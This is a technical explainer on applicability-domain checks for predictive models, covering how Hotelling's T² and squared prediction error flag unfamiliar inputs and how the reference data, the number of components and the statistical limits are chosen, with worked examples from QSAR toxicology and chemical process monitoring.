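# Applicability-domain checks for machine-learning predictions: Hotelling T² and squared prediction error as gates on unfamiliar inputs

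## What an applicability-domain check measures

An applicability-domain check measures how far a new input to a predictive model lies from the data on which the developers fitted and validated the model, and it flags the input when the distance passes a limit. Toxicologists use such checks on predictions computed from a molecule's structure, and process engineers use similar ones to monitor dozens of correlated sensors in a chemical plant. The two classical measures are Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error (SPE). Both require only the input, so a check can run before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

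A check is needed because a fitted model computes a prediction even from an input unlike its training data. *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?* (Yi, Arun and colleagues, 2021) tested a publicly available neural network that estimates a child's skeletal maturity, or bone age, from an X-ray of the hand. The network had been trained on 12,612 paediatric hand radiographs, and the study gave it images it was never meant to receive, some from elsewhere in radiology and some from outside it. A network of this type multiplies and sums pixel values until one number remains, and it does the same arithmetic on a photograph of a car as on a hand X-ray. It reports the result as an age in both cases, so an output of eleven years doesn't show which kind of image produced it.

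A much simpler model has the same property. OECD (2007) illustrates the idea with a series of alcohols in its guidance on quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), models that predict a chemical's effect from its structure. Suppose a chemist knows the narcotic effect of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol and fits a straight line against molecular weight. Pentanol falls between butanol and hexanol, and the line predicts its effect. Methanol is lighter than every alcohol in the fit, and octanol is heavier. The line also gives values for these two, but the guidance places them outside the model's domain.

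The OECD, through which member countries coordinate their rules on testing chemicals, defines the applicability domain as the space of structures and responses in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability". More generally, it is the region of input space in which validation has shown a model's predictions to be reliable enough for their use. The domain is specific to the model, so two models of the same chemicals have different domains if they use different descriptors (the numerical properties of a molecule that serve as inputs). A model's accuracy in validation holds only inside its own domain.

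Nobody can map that region directly, because doing so would require measured outcomes everywhere. A check instead measures how close an input is to the reference data, which is easier to compute. The reference data are the inputs developers use to build the check, normally the training or validation inputs.

That substitution makes it easy to confuse whether the input is unusual, whether the prediction is wrong, and whether the model's output indicates any uncertainty. Comparison with the five alcohols shows that octanol is unusual, but not whether the line's prediction for it is wrong, and the prediction may well be right. The opposite case, in which an ordinary-looking input gets a wrong prediction, is worse. Simple esters act on fish as narcotics, but a halogen atom next to the carbonyl group lets the molecule react with proteins and other large molecules, which makes it drastically more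 toxic. Such an ester can have an ordinary size and solubility, so a check built on those descriptors passes it even though the prediction is badly off. A model that returns only a number gives no indication of uncertainty, and if it also returns an error bar, that comes from the same fitted equations, which may themselves fail far from the data.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) has regulatory assessors record separately whether a substance lies within the domain and whether the prediction is reliable. It followed years of practice in which valid models sometimes produced unacceptable predictions. T² and SPE measure how unusual an input is. Whether unusual inputs also get worse predictions varies by model and has to be tested.

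### Why a range for each variable is not enough

The simplest check records the lowest and highest value of each variable in the reference data and flags any input with a value outside its range. This catches gross errors. *Assessing Model Applicability*, an online tutorial for clinical laboratories, shows a blood panel with a sodium of 83 and a glucose of 1500, when healthy values are near 140 and 100. A limit on either variable alone would flag that panel.

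When variables are correlated, checking each one separately can miss unusual combinations of values. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives an example with 20 groups of four measurements on two characteristics, x₁ and x₂. The means are 60.4 for x₁ and 18.5 for x₂, the standard deviations are 14.9 and 7.5, and the covariance in the chapter implies a correlation of 0.92. Separate charts for x₁ and x₂ flag no groups, but a joint chart flags groups 10 and 20, whose values are unusual only in combination.

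Suppose a measurement is compared with data that have the same means and covariance as before. Its x₁ is 82.7, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and its x₂ is 7.2, which is 1.5 below. Any sensible range check on each variable would accept both values. But when x₁ is near 83, x₂ is normally near 29, with a scatter of only about 3, so the pair does not fit the correlation between the two variables.

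On a plot, the reference data fill a narrow tilted ellipse, while the ranges of the two variables form an upright rectangle. At a correlation of 0.92, the ellipse covers about 31 percent of the smallest rectangle that contains it. A range check also accepts points in the rest of the rectangle, mostly two large corners, where there are no reference data. Each additional correlated variable tends to add more such corners.

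Checking many variables against separate limits also causes false alarms. Limits at three standard deviations flag 0.27 percent of ordinary values of a normally distributed variable. With 100 such variables, all independent, about 24 percent of ordinary inputs exceed at least one limit. Widening every limit lowers that rate but also enlarges the corners of the accepted region.

### Mean, covariance and Mahalanobis distance

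A joint check needs a description of how the variables vary together. The mean vector, x̄, lists the average of each variable. The covariance matrix, S, holds each variable's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of variables off the diagonal. The covariance is positive when two variables tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero when neither tendency holds.

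The Mahalanobis distance D combines the two:

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

With a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared. With several, the inverse matrix S⁻¹ rescales space so that a step counts for much less along a direction in which the reference data spread widely than along one in which they hardly vary. In the two-variable example, a point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both variables has D = 1.5, while a point 1.5 above on x₁ and 1.5 below on x₂ has D = 7.5. The two points are equally far from the centre in plain distance, measured in standard deviations. All points with the same D lie on an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables.

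The Mahalanobis distance depends on the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the inversion is easy to miss. The code in *Assessing Model Applicability* passes the covariance matrix itself to R's distance function, with the setting for an already inverted matrix. The function then gives the most weight to the directions in which the data vary most, when it should give them the least.

Sometimes S has no usable inverse. When variables are nearly redundant, the reference data vary little in some directions, and dividing by those tiny variances turns measurement noise into very large distances. When there are more variables than reference inputs, S has no inverse. This is common in process data. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995) analyzes 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor, each with 10 sensors read at 100 points in time, so the way 1,000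 variables vary together has to be learned from only 55 batches.

### Scores, residuals and the two distances

Principal component analysis (PCA) gets around this by describing the data in a few directions. After centring each variable on its mean, and usually dividing it by its standard deviation so that units do not matter, PCA finds the direction along which the reference data vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to that one, and so on. Each direction is a component. The weights that define component *a* form its loading vector, pₐ, of length one. The coordinate of an input along the component is its score:

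tₐ = pₐᵀ(x − x̄)

The variance of that score over the reference data is λₐ. The analyst keeps the first A components and drops the others, which leaves a component model. (Partial least squares, or PLS, chooses its directions with an eye to the outcome as well, and also yields scores and residuals.) From the A scores alone the component model can rebuild an approximation of the input:

x̂ = x̄ + t₁p₁ + … + t_A p_A

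The residual, x − x̂, is whatever the retained components do not reproduce. The two distances follow at once:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_A²/λ_A

SPE = |x − x̂|²

T² is the sum of the squared scores, each divided by that score's variance in the reference data, so a typical reference input has a T² near A. If the analyst kept every component, T² would equal the squared Mahalanobis distance and the residual would be zero. SPE, often called Q, is the squared length of the residual. The name "squared prediction error" misleads people because the "prediction" is the component model's reconstruction of the input, not the outcome that the main model predicts.

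In the two-variable example, after scaling, the leading component weights x₁ and x₂ equally and has a variance of 1.92. The second component is their difference, with a variance of 0.08. If we keep only the leading component, which carries 96 percent of the variance, we get the following results for three inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂), in standard deviations from the mean | D² | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
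| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 56.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (4, 4) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |

The input (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of zero because it lies at the centre of the data along the retained component. Only its SPE, about 56 times the reference average of 0.08, shows that it is unusual. The input (4, 4) is far from the centre but has zero residual, because it follows the usual relation between x₁ and x₂ well beyond the range of the data.

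With three variables and two components, the training data form a cloud of points flattened around a tilted plane. T² measures how far an input lies from the centre along the plane, relative to the cloud's spread in each direction. Points with equal T² form ellipses, or ellipsoids when more components are retained. SPE measures how far the input lies off the plane. Together, limits on T² and SPE enclose a thin elliptical disc. Both limits are needed because T² does not restrict distance from the plane and SPE does not restrict distance along it.

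Unlike D², SPE adds up the squared deviations in the discarded directions without dividing them by their variances, so a direction does not dominate the total just because the reference data barely vary along it. This makes SPE somewhat less sensitive. The same input, (1.5, −1.5), has a D² of 56.3 and an SPE of only 4.5. However, SPE can still be computed with 1,000 variables and 55 rows.

Nomikos and MacGregor fitted two components to all 55 batches in the reactor data and found both kinds of outlier. Batches 50 to 55 had scores unlike the rest, while batch 49 had ordinary scores and was detected only by its large residual. The laboratory's quality measurements, which usually arrived 12 hours or more after a batch finished, showed that eight batches had ended well outside the acceptable limit. Five of those were among the seven outliers. The sensor records of the other three, batches 40,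 41 and 42, looked normal in this first analysis even though the product was bad.

### Where the measures came from

Principal components go back to 1901, when Karl Pearson described lines and planes of closest fit to a set of points. The statistician Harold Hotelling developed them in 1933. He had already published T² in 1931, generalising Student's t-statistic from one variable to several correlated ones, and in 1947 he applied it to quality control in a study of the air testing of sample bombsights. Mahalanobis's distance dates from 1936 and grew out of comparisons of human skulls.

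The residual got its own test much later. In *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) proposed ways to test the residuals of a single observation or a group of observations. They assumed that the covariance matrix was known, which they thought reasonable for many quality-control applications. By the early 1990s, plant computers were logging too many correlated measurements to chart one by one, and chemical engineers, notably MacGregor's group, built monitoring schemes on PCA and PLS.

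In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for judging QSAR models used in chemical regulation. OECD (2004) lists "a defined domain of applicability" as the third because, according to the explanatory note, QSARs are reductionist models that can give reliable predictions only for some structures, properties and mechanisms of action. The principle does not specify a method for defining the domain. A common method reviewed in the 2007 guidance combines Hotelling's test with leverage, a quantity from linear regression that is equivalent to T² on a different scale.

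### Leverage and the variance of a prediction

In linear regression, the leverage h of an input measures how much influence its position gives it. A reference point far from the others pulls the fitted line towards itself, and small errors in the slope greatly change the prediction for a new input that is equally far away.

Take a regression of the outcome on an intercept and the A scores, fitted to N reference inputs. Leverage is h = zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z, where z is the vector (1, t₁, …, t_A) for the input in question and Z stacks the same vectors for the reference data. The scores have mean zero and no correlation with one another, so ZᵀZ is diagonal: N in the first place, then (N − 1)λₐ for each component. Inverting a diagonal matrix only means inverting its entries, and the result is

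h = 1/N + T²/(N − 1)

Leverage is therefore a straight-line function of T², and a limit on one is a limit on the other.

If the linear model is true and its errors are independent with constant variance σ², the prediction has variance σ²h, and the difference between the prediction and a new measurement has variance σ²(1 + h). Under these assumptions, uncertainty grows smoothly with T², with no sudden jump at the edge of the data.

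The standard error for a new measurement grows slowly with leverage, though. OECD's 2007 guidance plots a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish, built from 86 training chemicals. Its single descriptor, log Kow, expresses how readily a chemical dissolves in octanol (a stand-in for fat) rather than water. Two of the eight test chemicals exceed the guidance's warning leverage of 0.07. By the formula above, that level corresponds to a T² of 4.9, or a log Kow about 2.2 standard deviations from the training mean. At h = 0.07, the standard error is 3.4 percent larger than the noise alone, which is too small an increase to justify withholding a prediction.

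So the variance formula gives little reason to flag an input at the warning level. A better reason is that the linear relationship may no longer hold for that input, which h does not measure. The same guidance describes a series of aldehydes in which toxicity follows log Kow up to about ten carbon atoms. Beyond that, the mechanism of action changes and the relationship fails. A regression fitted to the shorter aldehydes would still give a modest standard error for the longer ones.

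SPE does not appear in the formula. A regression on the scores does not use the residual, so moving an input perpendicular to the sheet changes neither its prediction nor its leverage. The input (1.5, −1.5) from the table has a T² of zero, so it would get the smallest standard error the model can give.

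## Choosing the reference data and fitting the component model

T² and SPE depend on a mean, a set of loadings and a variance for each component, and the analyst estimates all of them from the reference data. The choice of rows, variables, scaling and number of components therefore determines which inputs the check will flag. Software has defaults for most of these choices, but a default that describes the data well can still do a poor job of screening a predictor's inputs.

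### Which rows count as validated

The reference data are usually all the training rows. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a Python library that turns molecules into numerical inputs, offers 11 applicability-domain checks, including Hotelling's T² and leverage, and fits them to the training data. The resulting region marks where the training data lie, but the predictor may perform poorly in some or all of it.

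In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) shuffled the outcomes among the rows of synthetic data, so the inputs no longer carried any information about the outcomes. The trained model then did no better than guessing the mean outcome at nearly every distance from the training inputs. Shuffling the outcomes doesn't change the inputs, so a component model fitted to those inputs would give the same T² and SPE as before.

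The only way to find out where the predictor works is to measure its error on held-out data. Schultz and colleagues repeatedly held out part of their data, including whole clusters of similar rows, and trained on the rest. They labelled a held-out row as inside the domain if the model's prediction was more accurate than predicting the mean outcome, then chose the distance cut-off that best reproduced these labels. Their distance came from a density estimate, but the labelling would work equally well with T² or SPE.

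Requiring a model only to predict better than the mean is a lenient standard, and a stricter one shrinks the accepted region. On one synthetic data set, Schultz and colleagues expressed errors as multiples of the outcome's mean absolute deviation. When they lowered the tolerated error from 1 to 0.25, the cut-off fell from 1.00 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, it fell to 0.27, and only 19 percent of the accepted rows met the tolerance.

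A region is validated for a particular size of error. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) defines a map model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. In one simulation with 500 training points in 50 tight clusters, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021, and leaving out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was close to the true error within its own area (0.024 and 0.043), but the area for the larger error was considerably larger. The choice of held-out rows can matter a great deal. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a model of forest biomass in central Africa that explained between 14 and 53 percent of the variance, depending on how its evaluators split the data.

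It's safer to drop whole regions of input space where the average held-out error is too high than to delete every reference row with a large error, because single errors are noisy and a row in a bad region can have a small error by luck. For one model of steel strength, the best cut-off that Schultz and colleagues found using single-row errors let in all the good rows and about as many bad ones. When they averaged the errors over groups of rows at similar distances, the same model's good and bad groups separated perfectly, although they warn that the grouping and the way they chose the cut-off can overfit. Dropping whole regions need not remove many rows. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied Schultz and colleagues' method to a model of how much energy it takes to pull an electron out of a surface,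 and most of the training rows fell inside the domain.

Process data need further sorting. Tanzilli, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) had 459 usable time points from a Barilla production line for *A Feasibility Study towards the On-Line Quality Assessment of Pesto Sauce Production*. A first PCA showed a distant cluster of spectra, all from restarts after a pause, and they removed these from the reference data. They then split each uninterrupted stretch by time, using roughly the first 65 percent for fitting and the rest for testing. A random split would have put near-identical neighbours in both sets.

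Sometimes normal conditions keep changing. In *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues monitored a wastewater plant that depends on temperature and storm water, and they refitted their models every two weeks on the latest two weeks of data. Frequent refitting suits fault detection, but it is risky for a gate on a predictor. Unless someone revalidates the predictor at the same time, the check gradually starts to accept conditions in which the predictor has not been tested.

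### Which variables enter

Suppose a predictor of product quality does not use room temperature, but the analyst includes it in the check. If temperature has its own component, an afternoon five standard deviations hotter than average adds 25 to T². The gate then withholds the prediction, even though temperature has no effect on it.

Irrelevant variables can also hide relevant deviations. For normally distributed data, the T² limit that 2.5 percent of ordinary inputs exceed is 7.4 with two components and 34.2 with 20. An input three standard deviations out along one component and ordinary along the others has a T² of about 10 in the small model and about 28 in the large one, so it exceeds the limit only in the small model.

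One remedy is to weight the variables. Meyer and Pebesma standardise each variable and multiply it by its importance, which they measure by how much the predictor's error grows when they scramble that variable's values. In a simulated map of Europe with 19 climate variables, only six of which generated the outcome, the correlation between distance to the nearest training point and the true error was 0.71 with the weights and 0.62 without them. This is only one case, and Meyer and Pebesma concede that the weighting has no formal statistical argument behind it. Weighting also leaves T² unchanged if the analyst keeps every component, because dividing by the variances cancels the weights. In a truncated model, the weights shift unimportant variables into the residual and keep their contribution there small.

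The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An input can differ in an unmeasured variable that affects the outcome and still have small T² and SPE. The halogenated esters in the previous section are an example. Linnenbrink and colleagues describe the same problem in mapping, where every available predictor can have familiar values in a new region even though the predictors relate differently to the outcome there. They still consider geographic distance informative in such cases because it may act as a proxy for the missing drivers.

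This complicates the advice to leave out whatever the predictor ignores. Room temperature may belong in the check if heat affects the product in a way that no other sensor records. The predictor's importance scores can't settle this, so someone who knows the process has to decide. Yamanaka and colleagues started from about a thousand recorded variables, chose 82 relevant to one line of the plant, and built separate models for different purposes, each using 16 to 78 of them.

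### Centring, scaling and preprocessing

Centring subtracts the reference mean from each variable. Without it, the first component may mostly point from zero to the mean of the data instead of showing how the data vary. Scaling then divides each variable by its standard deviation, so that no variable dominates just because of its units.

Suppose a process has three measurements: flow, with a standard deviation of 100 litres per hour; temperature, with 5 °C; and pH, with 0.1. Flow and temperature have a correlation of 0.8, and pH varies independently of both. If the analyst keeps one component, it is almost entirely flow in raw units because flow has the largest standard deviation. After scaling, the component weights flow and temperature equally.

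| Input (other variables at their means) | SPE in raw units (reference average 9.0) | SPE after scaling (reference average 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| pH 1.0 above its mean | 1.0 | 100 |
| Temperature 10 °C above its mean | 100 | 2.0 |

With a limit at five times the reference average, the raw check flags only the temperature input and the scaled check flags only the pH input. T² never exceeds 1.1 for either input. Scaling helps here because the pH input, at ten standard deviations from normal, is clearly the more unusual of the two. But the temperature input is also unusual, because temperature at average flow normally varies by only about 3 °C. The scaled check misses it because, after scaling, ordinary variation in pH makes up most of the SPE.

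The means and standard deviations must come from the reference data and stay fixed. Recentring each new batch on its own mean would remove the kind of shift the check is meant to detect.

Spectra usually need different treatment because all their readings are in the same unit. Tanzilli and colleagues scaled the red, green and blue values from a camera above the conveyor belt, but only centred their near-infrared spectra. At a wavelength where all samples absorb about the same amount of light, scaling would divide by a tiny standard deviation and inflate instrument noise to the size of a real signal. Before centring, the researchers smoothed each spectrum and took its second derivative, which removes a constant offset or a steady slope, both of which light scattering can produce.

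The check cannot detect anything that preprocessing removes. This does no harm if the predictor receives the same preprocessed spectra. But if the predictor works on raw spectra, an offset that preprocessing removes could spoil the prediction while T² and SPE stay low.

### Components from PCA or from the predictor

PCA does not use the outcome, whereas PLS chooses the directions in which the inputs have the greatest covariance with it. If the outcome of the three-variable process depended on pH alone, the first PLS component after scaling would be pH, and the input with the extreme pH would have a T² of 100. The first PCA component contains no pH, so the same input has a T² of zero and only its SPE is high.

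When the predictor is a PLS model, there is a good case for using its own components. The predictor is a regression on the component scores, so T² measures the leverage of the prediction, and variation that the predictor doesn't use falls into the residual. But a few PLS components may leave a lot of ordinary input variation in the residual, which makes a new kind of deviation harder to detect there.

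PCA needs no outcomes, so it can be fitted to the many inputs without measured outcomes, and one PCA check can serve several prediction models. It is also the natural choice for checking inputs to a random forest or a neural network, since these models have no PLS components to reuse. Tanzilli and colleagues used PCA for their monitoring charts and PLS to predict the pesto's fat content and consistency. Their consistency model used different preprocessing from the charts, so the charts could not serve directly as a gate on it.

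### How many components to keep

After scaling, the three-variable process has component variances of 1.8 for flow and temperature moving together, 1.0 for pH, and 0.2 for flow and temperature moving in opposite directions. Keeping two components instead of one moves pH from the residual into the model.

| Input | T², one component | SPE, one component | T², two components | SPE, two components |
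|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH 1.0 above its mean | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Temperature 10 °C above its mean | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reference average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The pH deviation moves entirely from SPE to T². The temperature input's SPE is still 2.0, but that is ten times the reference average instead of 1.7 times, so the check now flags it.

Analysts have several rules for choosing the number, and the rules disagree. Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, compared them on 16 sensors from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Keeping enough components to explain 80 percent of the variance gave eight. A minimum variance per component gave five. A scree plot, which shows the variances in descending order so that the analyst can stop where the curve flattens, gave three. Cross-validation, which adds a component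 only if it improves the reconstruction of held-out data, gave two. (Cross-validation for PCA has to hide some values within each held-out row. If the model can use the whole row to reconstruct it, every extra component appears to help.)

Another rule, the variance of the reconstruction error, treats a sensor as faulty and uses the component model to estimate its value from the other sensors. The number of components is the one that gives the smallest variance in the error of that estimate. This gave two components for an offset in a flow sensor and 12 for random noise in a pressure sensor.

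Tamura and Tsujita then looked for the number of components that made each fault stand out most against the limit. For the flow sensor, SPE was most sensitive with four components and T² with eight. For the noisy pressure sensor, SPE was most sensitive with 13 and T² with 14. They attribute this to a component that points nearly along the fault, which makes SPE sensitive while it is in the residual and T² sensitive once it is in the model. As a compromise across faults, they suggest using SPE from an 11-component model alongside T² from a 12-component one.

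Tamura and Tsujita's method needs examples of the faults, and an analyst building an applicability domain rarely knows in what way future inputs will be unfamiliar. The analyst can at least check whether a candidate model flags a few inputs known to be outside the domain, such as samples from another supplier. Keeping nearly all the components is also risky. In the simulation, several of the larger models gave false alarms on about 40 percent of 10,000 new points from normal operation, although their limits were meant to allow 5 percent. Tamura and Tsujita had to double or triple the limits to bring the rate back down.

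### Outliers in the reference data

An outlier among the reference rows shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance, which makes its own T² smaller. Because T² is tied to leverage, which cannot exceed 1, no row in a reference set of 20 can have a T² above about 18, however extreme its values. If four of the 20 rows share the same extreme values, each has a leverage of at most 1/4 and a T² of at most 3.8. An analyst who screened the reference data with ordinary T² would probably pass all four.

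Robust methods estimate the mean and covariance from the rows that are most consistent with one another. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) looks for the *h* rows, often three quarters of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning roughly that they occupy the least volume. It fails when there are more variables than rows in the subset, because the determinant is then always zero.

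ROBPCA, which Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden describe in *ROBPCA*, avoids this limit. The method first re-expresses the data in the directions that the rows span. It then projects all rows onto many lines, each drawn through two of the data points, and records each row's greatest distance from the bulk of the data on any line. The *h* least outlying rows define a preliminary set of components. Finally, the method projects every row onto those components and applies the MCD there, which gives the robust centre, loadings and variances. *RobPy* (2024) provides a Python version. Outliers also inflate the standard deviations used for scaling. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that the analyst can divide by a robust measure of spread instead.

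Hubert and colleagues tested ROBPCA on the spectra of 39 gasoline samples, six of which contained added alcohol. Classical PCA flagged only one of the six, by a small margin, while ROBPCA clearly separated all six. The first classical component had tilted towards the alcohol samples and had a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.01 for the first robust component.

Their glass data are harder to interpret. Classical PCA found no important outliers in 180 spectra, while ROBPCA set apart a group of 37 near the end of the series. Someone had cleaned the detector window before the last 38 measurements. The spectra in the group were valid, and if the laboratory kept using the clean window, future inputs would resemble them more closely than they resembled the majority. A check fitted without the group would then flag almost every new input. A robust fit can find such a group, but whether it belongs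 in the reference data depends on the predictor's held-out error on that group.

Robust fitting can also underestimate the components' variance when the data are clean. In simulations with 100 rows and four normally distributed variables, three components actually accounted for 93.3 percent of the variance. Classical PCA estimated 93.4 percent, and ROBPCA estimated 83.9 percent. T² divides by the component variances, so a robust fit tends to overstate T² for ordinary inputs. With 10 percent outliers, the classical estimate rose to an impossible 147.8 percent, while the robust estimate was 88.5 percent.

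### Too few rows for the number of variables

The covariance matrix has no inverse when the reference data have more variables than samples. The polymer reactor data of Nomikos and MacGregor, for example, have 1,000 variables and only 55 batches. After centring, the 55 rows can vary in at most 54 directions. The variance in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 946, is exactly zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by it.

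Keeping only the leading components leaves the low-variance directions to SPE, so T² doesn't divide by their small variances. Hubert and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of more than five rows per component, which led them to consider at most seven components for the 39 gasoline samples. With 54 components, the model would fit all 55 reactor batches exactly and give each an SPE of zero, but an ordinary new batch would still have a residual. Even with fewer components, the rows used for fitting have smaller residuals than new rows from the same source.

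Shrinkage keeps all the directions and raises the variances that are too small. It replaces the covariance matrix S with a mixture:

S* = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance of the variables, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. A direction with variance λ now has variance (1 − α)λ + αv, which is never zero, so S* has an inverse. In the previous section's two-variable example, the discarded direction had a variance of 0.08, and the input (1.5, −1.5) had a D² of 56.3. With α at 0.1, the variance becomes 0.172 and D² falls to 26.2. The analyst can choose α by fitting S* to part of the reference data with different values of α and keeping the value that makes the remaining rows most probable.

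When α is small and the discarded variances are close to zero, the shrunken distance is roughly T² + SPE/(αv). It therefore combines the two measures into one number, with α setting the weight of the residual. In the 946 directions where the reactor batches never varied, that weight is purely an assumption, and measuring how much normal operation varies there would require more batches.

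## Setting the limits for T² and SPE

A gate flags an input when its T² or SPE exceeds a limit. Analysts usually set this limit by choosing a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the gate is allowed to flag. At a rate of 1 percent, the limit is the 99th percentile of the statistic among new inputs from the same population as the reference data. This limit requires no measured outcomes, unlike one chosen from the predictor's errors. If the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, analysts can calculate the percentile with formulas. Otherwise, they have to estimate it from held-out data.

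Consider a process with three standardised inputs and 50 reference rows, in which every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.8. The three components have variances of 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The analyst keeps only the leading one, which carries 87 percent of the variance and weights the three inputs equally. If s is the sum of the inputs, the two distances are

T² = s²/7.8

SPE = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − s²/3

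### The T² limit for a new input

If the analyst knew the true mean and covariance, T² would be the sum of the squares of A independent standard normal scores, so it would follow a chi-squared distribution with A degrees of freedom. For one component, the 99 percent limit would be 6.63.

Estimating the mean and covariance from N rows makes large values of T² more common. The estimated mean is slightly off, which adds to a new input's typical distance from it. The estimated variances are also sometimes too small, and dividing by them inflates T². The limit that Nomikos and MacGregor use for a new input allows for both errors:

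T² limit = A(N² − 1)/(N(N − A)) × F(A, N − A)

Here F(A, N − A) is the 99th percentile of the F distribution with A and N − A degrees of freedom. The multiplier is the product of (N + 1)/N, which corrects for the estimated mean, and A(N − 1)/(N − A), which comes from the estimated covariance. With A = 1 and N = 50, the multiplier is 1.02 and the F value is 7.18, so the limit is 7.33.

*Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) gives the same formula for charts of the original variables, with the number of variables in place of A. The formula is exact for those charts when the data are normal, but approximate for PCA scores, because the PCA directions are computed from the same rows as the variances.

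Yamanaka and colleagues note that the formula approaches the chi-squared limit as N grows. The number of rows needed to get close to it depends on the number of components.

| Components | Reference rows | Chi-squared limit | Limit for a new input | Ordinary inputs above the chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6.63 | 7.33 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 50 | 23.2 | 35.0 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 1.2% |

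A chi-squared limit is good enough with about 100 rows per component. With five rows per component, it produces eight times as many false alarms as intended.

### Inputs that helped fit the model

Each reference row is used to estimate the mean and covariance, which lowers its own T². That T² can never exceed (N − 1)²/N, or 48.02 for 50 rows. The F distribution has no upper bound, so it cannot describe the T² values of these rows.

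*The SHEWHART Procedure*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives the exact distribution of T² for a fitted row when the data are normal, and credits the result to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring. For A variables, this T² is (N − 1)²/N times a beta variable with parameters A/2 and (N − A − 1)/2. In the three-input process, the 99 percent limit is 6.26 for a fitted row, compared with 7.33 for a new input.

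The gap between the beta limit and the limit for new inputs widens with more components or fewer rows. Nomikos and MacGregor kept 36 of their 55 reactor batches as reference data and fitted three components. Their 99 percent beta limit is equivalent to a T² of 10.0, while the formula for a new batch gives 14.5. With ten components and 50 rows, the 99 percent beta limit is 20.1, and about 14 percent of ordinary new inputs would exceed it.

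Quality engineers call the screening of reference data Phase I and the monitoring of new data Phase II, and *Multivariate Control Charts* treats the two separately. In an applicability-domain check, the beta limit applies when the analyst looks for outliers among the reference rows, and the F limit applies when the gate checks new inputs.

### Converting a warning leverage

QSAR modellers often set their limit on leverage instead. With k descriptors and N training chemicals, the usual warning level is 3(k + 1)/N, which is three times the average leverage of the training set. For one component and 50 rows it is 0.12. Since h = 1/N + T²/(N − 1), the equivalent T² is

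49 × (0.12 − 0.02) = 4.9

This is stricter than the 99 percent limit of 7.33 and flags about 3.3 percent of ordinary inputs.

The three-times rule doesn't set a fixed false-alarm rate, so two QSAR models that both use it can flag very different shares of ordinary chemicals. For a large training set and k descriptors, the warning leverage corresponds to a T² of about 3k + 2. If the descriptors are normally distributed, about 2.5 percent of ordinary chemicals exceed that value with one descriptor, but only about 0.04 percent do with ten.

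### The SPE limit

SPE is the sum of the squared scores on the discarded components. For normal data, each of those squared scores is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, multiplied by that component's variance λ. When the variances differ, the sum has no simple percentile formula, and analysts use an approximation based on three totals over the discarded components:

θ₁ = Σλ, θ₂ = Σλ², θ₃ = Σλ³

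The mean of SPE is θ₁ and its variance is 2θ₂. SPE has a long upper tail, so a normal approximation to SPE itself works poorly. Jackson and Mudholkar's limit raises SPE to a power, h₀, that makes its distribution nearly normal:

h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

SPE limit = θ₁ × [1 + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

For a 99 percent limit, z is 2.33. In the three-input process, the discarded variances are 0.2 and 0.2, so θ₁ = 0.4, θ₂ = 0.08, θ₃ = 0.016 and h₀ = 1/3. The bracketed expression is 1 + 0.775 − 0.111 = 1.664. Cubing this and multiplying by θ₁ gives an SPE limit of 1.84.

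The statistician George Box had proposed a simpler approximation in 1954. It replaces the distribution of SPE with a chi-squared distribution that has h degrees of freedom and is multiplied by g, where

g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂

These values give the approximation the same mean and variance as SPE. In the example, g = 0.2 and h = 2, so the limit is 0.2 × 9.21 = 1.84. Box's result is exact here because the two discarded variances are equal, and Jackson and Mudholkar's limit agrees with it to two decimals.

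Nomikos and MacGregor show that the two approximations nearly coincide when θ₂² is close to θ₁θ₃, which they expect once the model has extracted most of the significant components. The approximations can diverge if the analyst discards a component that is much larger than the other discarded ones, though such a component probably belongs in the model. For example, if one discarded component has a variance of 1 and a hundred others have variances of 0.01 each, the true 99 percent limit is about 7.6, but Box's formula gives 6.7 and Jackson and Mudholkar's gives 10.9.

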